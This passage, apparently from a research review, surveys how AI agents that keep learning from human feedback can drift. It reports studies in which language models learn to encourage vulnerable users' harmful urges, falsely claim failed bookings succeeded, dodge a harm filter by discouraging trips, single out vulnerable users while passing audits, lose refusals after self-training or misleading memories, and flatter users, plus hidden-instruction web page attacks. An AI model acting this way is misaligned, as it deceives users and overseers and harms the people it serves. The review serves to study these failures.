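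Both of these assistants learn from users who answer, confirm or correct them. Learning only by watching is harder. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 290 synthetic preferences, such as washing fruit before cutting it. The model being tested receives three recordings of simulated household activity, then a vague instruction in a new room.

Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified the relevant preference from video 57.7 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 85.3 per cent of the time, but it was given written logs of every action instead of video. Without any recordings, accuracy fell to 23.1 and 50.4 per cent respectively, so both models were using the recorded behaviour and not just relying on what most people like.

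Xu and colleagues also tested understanding the user separately from planning the task. For preferences about where things go and how to handle them, the correct plans were about 16 steps long. When Gemini planned directly from the videos, its plans were on average 8.7 edits away from the correct ones. The distance fell to 4.3 when it first wrote down its guess about the preference, and to 0.16 when the researchers told it the preference, so it could plan almost perfectly once it knew what the user wanted. In a home, writing the guess down would also let the user read it and object. But the test counts whatever the recordings show as the preference, even if it is a bad habit rather than a considered choice.

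Real people are also less consistent than synthetic ones. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysed feedback from 50 people who watched an agent learn three video games and rated it continuously between −1 and 1, in sessions of 5 or 10 minutes. Clips from different parts of a session often had very different ratings even when they looked nearly identical. Ji and Chen suggest that trainers reward a beginner for exploring and later expect it to reach the goal, which fits the shifting standards that MacGlashan and colleagues found with their virtual dogs. Some of the variation may be good judgement, though. Searching a corner is sensible the first time but pointless the third, and a clip of three images can't show whether the agent has searched there before.

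Ji and Chen address this problem by comparing neighbouring moments. They assume that the trainer's standard stays steady over ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds. Their software turns the ten ratings into 45 pairs and learns which clip in each pair the trainer preferred, treating very small differences as ties.

A model of the trainers then supplied the reward in place of people for another 15 to 50 minutes of training. Agents trained on comparisons beat those trained on raw ratings in all three games when the data came from the 15 people with the best scores on cognitive tests, but fell slightly behind in one game when it came from all 50. Letting the 50 models of individual trainers vote on each comparison worked best, and in two games it beat an expert-designed reward.

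A five-second window works for a treasure hunt. But a method that compares only neighbouring moments can't compare the old man's reaction to a walk reminder in October with his reaction in March, so it would miss the evidence of whether his preferences had shifted.

Voting can hide real differences in what people want. In a game, a trainer who disagrees with the other 49 is probably mistaken, because everyone is aiming for the same score, but when households disagree, the agent may need to learn those differences. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that a single shared policy often neglects minority preferences, while one user's ratings are too few and too noisy to train a policy reliably. They sort users into groups with similar preferences and train one policy for each group. In simulated tests of walking and running, this served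 users better overall than one policy for everybody or one for each person. Engineers also have only a few policies to check before release, which matters for devices that need regulatory approval, such as powered leg supports.

Brain signals are even less deliberate feedback than the groans and raised pulses that FaGeL's designers wanted to learn from. When people see a robot make a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response called an error-related potential. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used recordings from 12 people to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles such as a lemon and a cereal box. A classifier estimated the probability *p* that a recording contained an error response. The arm's reward included 1 − *p*, along with rewards for finishing and penalties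 for collisions.

Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts. An arm with a detailed hand-designed reward succeeded in 54 per cent, and one with only rewards for finishing and penalties for collisions never succeeded. A noisy, involuntary signal can therefore guide learning. However, the 12 people had watched a robot in an earlier study and never saw this arm. The researchers replayed their recordings to imitate live feedback. The recordings can't contain anyone's opinion of this arm's route, so the simulation needs another rule for when to replay a response to a mistake. The researchers also judged the arm's path against an ideal path chosen in advance, rather than asking people which path they liked.

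False alarms would also be a problem in a home. The classifier was right between 70 and 90 per cent of the time for most of the 12 people. Suppose it is right 80 per cent of the time, both when the agent makes a mistake and when it doesn't, and that the agent makes 5 mistakes in 100 actions. The classifier would detect 4 of the mistakes and raise 19 false alarms, so more than four in five of its detections of disapproval would be wrong.

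People make physical corrections on purpose, and these are probably the best signal for a robot that handles objects. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up objects and put them down, and who could interrupt and redirect it. The way a person redirects the arm suggests where they want it to go, and the moment they step in suggests when its behaviour stopped being acceptable.

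Wang and Fitzgerald trained one model on each kind. The first learns that the corrected movement is better than the planned one, and it was especially good at inferring the goal. The second is based on the assumption that the person sees the robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse until they intervene. It was best at predicting how soon the person would intervene, with an average error of roughly one second. A combination of the two did well at both tasks, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

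The experiment used only recordings, and the learned values never controlled the arm, so it cannot show whether using them would reduce the number of corrections people have to make. It also did not test whether the participants' preferences changed. The method cannot learn from people who never step in, whether because they are satisfied, too tired to object or unaware that they can interrupt the robot.

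### When people change

Other experiments measure how machines affect people. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) adapted a classic test of peer pressure, in which a participant compares the lengths of lines after hearing a group give answers that are sometimes obviously wrong. In this version, the group was three small humanoid robots. Forty-three children aged seven to nine answered correctly 87 per cent of the time when alone and 75 per cent of the time with the robots. Of the wrong answers they gave with the robots, 74 per cent matched the robots' answers. Adults conformed to a group of people but not to the robots.

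The robots learned nothing about the children, and a child who repeats a wrong answer may not believe it. Still, the difference between children and adults matters in a shared home. If the old man ignores the agent's suggestions and his grandchild goes along with them, the agent will record more and more approval from the person it influences most easily.

Adults can also become harder to influence with practice. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2023) studies robots that choose their movements to steer people's reactions, as an automated car might edge forward to make another driver give way. These robots plan as if the person will respond in whatever way suits them best. In experiments, the robots influenced people at first but became less effective over repeated interactions, as people learned to anticipate them. Robots that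 acted less predictably kept more of their influence.

This counts against any model in which a person drifts towards the agent at a constant rate, including the example of the woman and her walks, because people who recognise a pattern can resist it. The second finding is less comforting, since an agent that gains from influencing people would also gain from being hard to predict. The study also measured how people acted, not what they valued, and a driver who gives way to a car that drives aggressively has changed tactics but probably still dislikes the car.

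Glickman and Sharot (2024) found in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* that interacting with a biased AI can make people's own judgements more biased. In one experiment, people judged whether each set of faces was more sad or more happy overall. They chose "more sad" about 53 per cent of the time, a slight bias. A neural network trained on their answers chose it about 65 per cent of the time. After seeing the network's answers, new participants became more likely to judge faces as sad. Interaction with other people amplified the bias much less.

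A network can exaggerate a bias even if it has no incentive to change people. If the faces gave no clue, the network would best predict the answers by guessing "more sad" every time, which would match 53 per cent of them. The same could happen in a home. If the old man chooses his armchair on 53 afternoons out of 100 and a walk on the other 47, for no reason that the sensors can detect, an agent that prepares for his most likely choice will warm the armchair on all 100.

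Glickman and Sharot's experiments involved 1,401 people, who often didn't realise how much the AI had influenced them. A household therefore probably couldn't protect itself by asking its members whether the agent had changed them. However, an accurate AI improved people's judgements. The experiments used answers on a screen, not a robot or a sensor-equipped room, and the faces experiment completed the feedback loop only once. A second loop would need another network, trained on the sadder answers of the people the first network influenced.

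Longer studies in homes have concentrated on people with a clearly defined need. Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (2018), in *Improving social skills in children with ASD using a long-term, in-home social robot*, placed a robot with the families of 12 autistic children for a month. Each child spent half an hour a day with the robot and a caregiver on stories and games about other people's feelings and points of view, and the robot adjusted the difficulty based on the child's past performance. By the end, the children were better at sharing attention with an adult, even when the robot was absent. Measuring this skill was a much stronger test than measuring whether the children enjoyed the games, because they use the skill in the rest of their lives.

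Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) came closer still to an embodied agent that keeps learning at home. *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes a robot that used reinforcement learning to adjust its feedback and the difficulty of its exercises. It spent about a month with each of 17 children aged three to seven. Every child improved in the skills the exercises targeted and remembered the material later, and the families found the robot useful.

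This is probably the best experimental support for Liu and Chen's hope, since the robot adapted to real people and they changed for the better. But adults had decided in advance what the children should learn, and the designers had chosen exercises in which the answers showed the robot whether the children were learning it. The signal the robot adapted to therefore matched what the children needed. A robot that adapted to whatever made the children smile might have made the exercises too easy.

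### How much of the loop the experiments closed

Most of the experiments cover only part of the feedback loop between agent and person.

| Experiment | People | Change in the people | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Simulated | Scripted | 30 different requests per phase | Matching the character's preference |
| Lim and colleagues | Simulated | Scripted | 8 requests | Matching the scripted preference |
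| Ji and Chen | Real, recorded | Shifting standards in ratings | 5 or 10 minutes of feedback | Performance in the game |
| Kim and colleagues, on brain signals | Real, replayed | Not studied | Up to 150 simulated episodes | Task success and path |
| Wang and Fitzgerald | Real, recorded | Not studied | Single robot movements | Inferring goals, predicting corrections |
| Glickman and Sharot | Real | Measured | Short experiments | Bias and accuracy of judgements |
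| Clabaugh and colleagues | Real | Measured | About a month | Skills and engagement |

Only the home studies measured anything close to wellbeing, and they measured particular skills rather than health or satisfaction with life. The other studies measured task success, agreement with a preference or accuracy of judgement. A month is long enough for a child to learn from a robot's exercises, but a man might take a whole winter to lose the strength and the wish to walk.

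Clabaugh and colleagues' robot learned repeatedly from children who were changing, so in a limited sense it closed the loop. However, all 17 children had the learning robot, so it is hard to tell how much of their improvement came from its learning and how much from a month of practice. A robot with a fixed series of exercises might have done nearly as well. The study also focused on teaching skills and wasn't designed to detect whether the robot had shaped the children's preferences to suit itself.

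Comparing learning agents with frozen ones would help with the first problem, but it wouldn't show whether adaptation itself influences people. Learning agents would probably also make different suggestions, and those suggestions might change people whether or not the agent had adapted to them. Psychologists deal with this by adding a "yoked" group. Each household in that group would receive the same suggestions, at the same times, as a partner household with a learning agent, but the agent would be responding only to the partner household. If preferences changed more in the partner household, the adaptation would be the likely cause.

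The experiment would need about 189 households, a manageable number, with 63 in each of the three groups. This assumes that the change in people's weekly walks over a year has a standard deviation of 2, and that the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of one walk a week between two groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A doctor who didn't know which group a household was in could test people's strength and balance at the start and the end. The researchers could also switch the agents off for the last two months to see whether people returned to their old habits.

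## Experiments with language agents that keep learning

A year-long trial in 189 homes would be slow and expensive. Researchers can run the same learning cycle much faster with language agents, which act mainly through text. One such experiment covers a simulated year of nightly updates. The results are also directly relevant to FaGeL, which receives its sensor readings as text and learns from written comments.

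Language agents are least comparable to embodied agents in what they sense and how they can act. A user who types "shorter, please" tells the agent what was wrong, whereas an embodied agent may have to work out why someone groaned. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, describe text messages as the minimal form of human interaction. A chatbot also can't dim the lights, and a simulated user can't lose leg strength from moving too little. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how repeated updates change an agent than of how the agent affects people.

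### Learning from real conversations

People often correct chatbots without being asked. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27 per cent of users' messages repeated an earlier request and added feedback. Only 1.25 per cent expressed praise, so a system that learned from praise alone would have little data.

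In their method, the model uses each complaint to rewrite its answer, and training then makes the rewrite more likely than the original. When a request has no follow-up, the model writes 64 answers. A reward model, which predicts how good an answer is, ranks them using a summary of that user's past conversations, and training makes the highest-ranked answer more likely than the lowest-ranked one.

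Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and used an OpenAI model to compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama's win rate rose from 32.5 per cent before training to 52.0 per cent with the rewriting method, and to 54.9 per cent when it also received a summary of the user's history. Ten people, who made 50 comparisons each, preferred the trained model to the untrained one about 73 per cent of the time for the rewriting method and 74 per cent for the ranking method.

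Most of this gain depended on a filter. It discarded rewrites that the reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality data. Without it, the rewriting method gained 2.5 points instead of 23.4. Jin and colleagues explain that real conversations include harmful feedback and complaints that contradict earlier requests. A home agent would probably need a similar filter, and whoever built it would decide which of the old man's reactions counted.

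The experiment did not test a full feedback loop between users and the model. Its users had been talking to ChatGPT, and the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's, so each complaint in the training data was originally about a ChatGPT answer. No users talked to the improved model to provide data for another round of training. Jin and colleagues expect continuous updating to bring major further gains, but they did not test this.

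Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, manage without a reward model. Their method resembles FaGeL's training rule, because it compares the probability of each token with and without the user's reaction. The signal for a token is

*A* = ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀),

where *p*₀ is its probability given the conversation so far, and *p*₁ is its probability when the model has also seen the user's next message. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. If the complaint lowers the probability of "water" from 0.50 to 0.05 (invented figures), *A* is about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. If the user had changed the subject instead, the two probabilities would have been almost equal and the update close to zero.

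A home agent could use this property to ignore a groan caused by a sore hip. But the model would have to recognise the groan as irrelevant, and FaGeL might leave the hip out of its written summary.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small open models on 14,000 logged conversations, chosen because they contained a lot of feedback. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B improved on all five main tests. For example, its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent. A smaller version gained 8.2 points on a general test of answer quality but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding. When trained on unfiltered conversations, Qwen3-8B still improved at following instructions but lost 0.6 points on the difficult tasks. None of the five tests measured whether the models still refused dangerous requests.

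In a second experiment, the model did learn from its own interactions, with language models playing the users. After 50 interactions with a user who wanted concise, casual answers for beginners, the trained model beat its original version more than 85 per cent of the time. When the researchers reversed a user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed what it had learned.

Such fast learning is welcome for writing style but riskier for safety, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. They also show that, under idealised assumptions, it maximises a hidden reward that the user's reactions express. Because this result is about preferences, it would apply equally to a user who wanted to hear that sitting all winter was fine.

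### A year of nightly lessons

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied what happens when the updates continue for weeks or months. In the main experiments a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, attempts 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. A judge chooses which attempts to learn from, and training at night makes the model more likely to repeat them. The model also takes regular exams on 50 shopping tasks that it never practises, with scores from 0 to 100. Kongsilp compared several judges, using four or five runs for each:

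| Who chooses the lessons | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome of each purchase | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself, without the user's reaction | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the user's reaction | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no learning) | 14.2 |

The models that judged themselves learned quickly and then lost most of what they had gained. Those that never saw the user's reaction averaged 55 on day 7 and about half that a week later. Kongsilp then ran five self-judging models for a simulated year, this time showing them the user's reactions. Their scores peaked at about 52 around day 6, fell back to the starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. A single model that learned from true outcomes finished at 61. Most of the decline in these runs came after the first week, but in a six-day pilot one self-judging model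 rose from 13 to 34 and then fell to 9.

Users' politeness caused some of the worst failures. Kongsilp built a separate model that read only the request and the user's reaction, and tested its second version with more realistic simulated users. Three of the five runs collapsed after the first night because each had learned from between one and three failures for which the user had thanked the agent. After the agent bought nothing, one user wrote, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!"

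The third version first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. With this check, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes. By day 60, the same four had fallen to between 9 and 22. Their lessons still contained almost no failures, but there were too few lessons to maintain the skill. An agent that waits for clear verdicts from a quiet old man could have the same problem.

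Kongsilp also ran a customer-service test in which the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the company's records. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, yet in 80 per cent of the attempts it selected, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. Lang and colleagues analysed this problem of unseen outcomes in theory.

The shopping results concern a simple skill, not values. Before training, the model bought something in only 19 per cent of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it bought something in 99 per cent, but the products matched the requests no better than before. A larger model might also judge itself more accurately. Still, this experiment tests continued learning from daily reactions more directly than Liu and Chen's experiment does, and how the agent turned out depended on who chose the lessons.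 Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among the lessons correlated at −0.81 with the outcome.

### Training for approval

Kongsilp's agents learned from failures because their judges made mistakes. The problem is more serious when harmful behaviour reliably earns approval, because training will then favour it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B, which had already gone through safety training.

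Simulated users talked to the model and rated its answers. Training made highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The researchers then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. They divided the four settings into 28 sub-environments, such as theft or substance abuse.

| Setting | Sub-environments | Situation | What the model learned to do |
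|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | The user feels a harmful urge | Encourage the urge |
| Booking assistance | 4 | The booking tool fails, out of the user's sight | Claim success, discourage the trip or ignore the failure |
| Action advice | 8 | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | 4 | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

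The original model almost always behaved well, except in some of its action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The conversations lasted only one or two steps, so a short planning horizon did not prevent this. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did not significantly increase harm. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

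In these runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Vulnerable users had backgrounds that suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement of their urges. The others were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users' urges and give everyone else sound advice. It did so even when the background text didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

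This sort of targeting is hard to detect. If 2 per cent of users were vulnerable and a model harmed nine in ten of them and nobody else, a random audit would find harm in only 1.8 per cent of conversations. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored about the same as the original. Even models trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored no worse. The tests didn't include the kinds of conversation in which the models had learned to misbehave.

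The model's explanations were not much help either. Williams and colleagues asked a model trained with users of whom 10 per cent were vulnerable to write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this isn't firm evidence of an intention to manipulate. But an engineer who checked a home agent by reading its explanations might see only stated concern for the old man's comfort.

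Williams and colleagues tried two remedies during training:

- **Adding safety data.** They mixed in examples of safe and unsafe answers, which made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering conversations.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations that it considered harmful before the model could learn from them. The researchers tried four versions, including a detailed set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

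In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather, and the filter was less likely to catch this. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught much of the harmful material, but the model learned to misbehave from the borderline conversations that remained.

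### How much depends on simulated users

The researchers wrote the prompts that made their simulated users approve of harm, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use. The action-advice setting is especially artificial, since users who choose the harmful action then have a good experience and may rate the agent more highly. Williams and colleagues themselves call this setup unrealistic.

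The objection is weaker against the finding about targeting. That experiment assumes that a few simulated users reward harmful answers, and tests whether training leads the model to identify those users and treat them differently. For a company with millions of users, the result matters even if only a small minority reward harmful answers. In a home the proportion could be far higher, because an agent that learns from one household might get all its feedback from one vulnerable person.

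Real feedback could also correct some faults that the simulation leaves in place. A traveller whose ticket doesn't exist will find out at the airport, and an angry rating then could outweigh the earlier praise, but only if the software linked it to the original conversation. Real feedback would help the old man less, because he may never connect his weak legs with the comfortable evenings he spent over the winter.

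Williams and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with real users, because it would be costly and could raise ethical problems. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), which used real people as raters and found that training on human feedback can make language models better at misleading the raters about factual and coding questions. That study supports the general mechanism, but the stakes were lower and the model had no information about who would judge it, so it doesn't show that models would target vulnerable people.

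In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a partial test on four newer open models with between 27 and 235 billion parameters. They trained each model on conversations that simulated users had rated highly, and compared the results for biased and normal users. Training on conversations that biased users favoured consistently made the models more likely to contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure. The effect was larger when the models learned to copy those conversations than when they were trained with the method Williams and colleagues used. So newer and larger models can also learn dishonesty from biased approval. But these users were simulated too, and the test measured general dishonesty, not whether the models singled out vulnerable people.

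### Forgetting safety training

An agent can become less safe even if nobody rewards unsafe behaviour. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examined models that practise on tasks they set themselves. One such system invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Its training involves no user approval. The researchers found that models could become less safe even when their practice data contained no explicitly harmful material.

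All the models they tested in this way gave fewer safe responses afterwards. Safety declined gradually in two models that they checked every ten steps over 200 training steps. Several of the models were base models, which have had little safety training to lose. A clearer case is an agent that operates a computer and practises on the kinds of task it has recently failed. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before this practice, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

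In a home, this could weaken the warnings of a robot that practises folding laundry at night. Kongsilp observed a related effect with ordinary skills in the customer-service test. Even training on true successes lowered the overall score, because the lessons covered the agent's skills unevenly.

Shao and colleagues tried to repair one of the self-trained models with brief additional safety training. Its share of safe responses rose from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training.

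### Misleading memories

An agent can also change its behaviour without updating its weights, by storing past experiences and consulting them later. Lim and colleagues' smart-home assistant learns this way, and FaGeL consults a history of its user when it plans. The method seems safer than retraining because the original model is unchanged.

Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent solved software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had worked. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without these notes. It refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without the notes and 54.4 per cent with them. The share of requests that produced successful harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, so many of the requests it stopped refusing still did not result in a usable program.

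The weights were the same in both conditions, so forgetting in the usual sense can't explain the drop. But the comparison doesn't show which aspect of the notes mattered. They may have contained bad advice, or a page of successful coding strategies may have led the agent to treat every request as another problem to solve. Giving the agent equally long notes on an unrelated subject would help distinguish these explanations.

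A second test is closer to the claim about human feedback. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the history led the agent to reassure a patient who had been shot and suggest deep breathing. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models at the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had earned approval over the interests of users or other affected people. Without the histories, none of the seven models made an unsafe choice.

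Because the researchers wrote the histories, we can't use these figures to estimate how often ordinary use would produce such misleading records. The researchers also let an agent build its own memory over 100 simulated customer-service conversations, and tested it on ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until it suddenly collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. A household agent could similarly draw the wrong lesson from one occasion when people were grateful.

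Shao and colleagues tried to fix this by telling the agents to treat memories as references, not rules, and to decide independently. This raised the coding agent's refusal rate to 66.9 per cent, recovering a little over a quarter of what it had lost. In the curated cases, the average rate of unsafe choices fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent.

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues reported results for 11 newer models on 40 cases of the same design. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses for six of these models, averaged over the four fields.

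| Model | No memory | With memory | With memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 62.5 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5 | 77.5 | 37.5 |
| Grok 4 | 12.5 | 75 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 15 | 65 | 65 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 12.5 | 77.5 | 82.5 |

Newer models were therefore not generally resistant to the problem, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that it is avoidable, at least in these cases. The results don't show why that model differed. The warning helped some models greatly and others not at all. Seed-OSS-36B did slightly worse with it, though the 5-point difference is only two cases out of 40.

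The averages also don't show how much results differed between fields. In sales, every model except Claude gave unsafe responses at least 40 per cent of the time even without memory, so memory explains only part of the problem there. The evidence that memory causes unsafe responses is much stronger in customer service. Without memory, nine of the ten models other than Claude gave no unsafe responses and the tenth did so 10 per cent of the time. With memory, all ten did so at least 90 per cent of the time. The warning removed the problem for GPT-5.2 in sales but made no difference in customer service.

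Experience can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file that guides their behaviour. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried to trick each model with 30 web pages containing hidden instructions. Ten of these attacks worked on the most vulnerable model, compared with 16 before, and the other three models improved slightly or moderately. About a third of the forum's 100 most popular posts were about safety, which probably explains the improvement. A learning agent's behaviour depends heavily on what it happens to read or hear, and it would encounter far fewer discussions of security in a household.

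### Finding the cause of a decline

Gaming feedback, forgetting and misleading memories can cause the same symptom but need different repairs. Suppose the agent in the old man's flat stops warning him about pans left on the hob. Engineers could start by clearing its memory. If the warnings return, stored experiences were the cause, as they were with the coding agent, and deleting the misleading ones should fix the immediate problem.

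If the warnings don't return, training has probably changed the weights, and the engineers could check which other warnings have disappeared. The old man often grumbled about the hob warnings, but he has never received a carbon monoxide alert. If the agent still gives that alert in a simulation, it has probably learned to avoid his grumbles. Adding safety data may then do little while his grumbles still lower the reward, as Williams and colleagues found. If the carbon monoxide alert has disappeared too, forgetting is more likely, and practising the lost warnings should help to some extent.

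This second check isn't conclusive, because Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often spread to others. An agent that had learned to keep quiet about the hob might keep quiet about carbon monoxide for the same reason. The causes can also occur together. The customer-service agent drew its bad lesson from a customer's high rating and stored it in memory. Clearing the memory would remove the lesson, but the agent could relearn it from the next customer pleased with an undeserved refund.

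## Records of deployed systems that learn from users

Some companies already train the systems they sell on their customers' reactions. Their reports cover real users, unlike most of the experiments on language agents, but the companies choose what to measure and publish.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then gave a fuller account of the training and the decision to release in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

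OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

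A small example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose a user wants to resign in a rage. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on expected thumbs, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer leads by

0.2 × (1 − *w*) − 0.4 × *w* = 0.2 − 0.6*w*.

With *w* at 0.2, the honest answer leads the flattering one by 0.08. A change that raises *w* to 0.3 reduces the lead to 0.02, so the honest answer still wins and the change passes its test. A second change of the same size would also pass if engineers tested it alone. Together, the two changes raise *w* to 0.4, and the flattering answer wins by 0.04.

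Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test that gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. The offline tests, which use prepared questions, also looked good, though none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the test results were good, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

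The A/B test results deserved less trust than they got. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to win thumbs-up would get good thumbs ratings whether or not its answers were good for people. The test therefore largely repeated the measurement used in the new reward signal, while the testers were judging something else.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and spent two days watching how people used the model. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

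User feedback therefore helped both to cause the fault and to expose it. Two days is quick for a service with 500 million weekly users, but the change was unusually easy to see because users could compare the model with the one they had talked to a few days earlier. The people who rated MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dogs relied on a similar contrast. The old man would have no such contrast if his agent became a little more agreeable every week from October to March.

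OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good, to give testers' judgement more weight, to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to announce even subtle updates. It also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when it uses feedback. This should help with advice people come to regret, such as the angry resignation, but less with a habit they continue to enjoy.

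The cause of the episode is less certain than the events themselves. Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so it implicates the update as a whole but doesn't show which part was responsible. To separate the effects of the three kinds of change that OpenAI names, engineers would have to train eight versions of the model, one for each combination. Neither of OpenAI's statements includes such a comparison. The thumbs signal is a plausible cause, especially since Williams and colleagues produced similar behaviour by training on simulated approval, but OpenAI says only that the signal "likely" amplified the shift.

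### Whether later models flatter less

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained its next main model to be less sycophantic by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of messages, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning version 0.040. In early tests with real traffic, the standard model gave sycophantic answers 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 per cent less often to paying users.

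The improvement is large, but the training was designed to lower the quantity being measured. If the scores used in testing had the same gaps as those used in training, subtler flattery would go undetected in both. The measurement on real traffic is more reassuring than the one on fixed messages because it covers questions that people asked.

In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance on its chatbot. It also reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of its standards.

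Tests of other companies' models don't show a steady decline. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of three generations of Google's Gemini models based on more than 8,000 scored answers, reports mean sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The newest generation was statistically indistinguishable from the oldest. The rise from 2.0 to 2.5 was real but modest. In random pairs of answers, one from each model, the Gemini 2.5 answer was the more sycophantic one only 19 percentage points more often than the reverse.

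Averages can also hide how easily a model gives in to users. In *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026), researchers used five versions of a prompt to ask four models about a dementia care measure that risked deceiving the patient. They counted how many of seven criteria for a careful answer each response met.

| Model | Criteria met, first version | Criteria met, fifth version |
|---|---|---|
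| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large | 6.0 | 0.2 |

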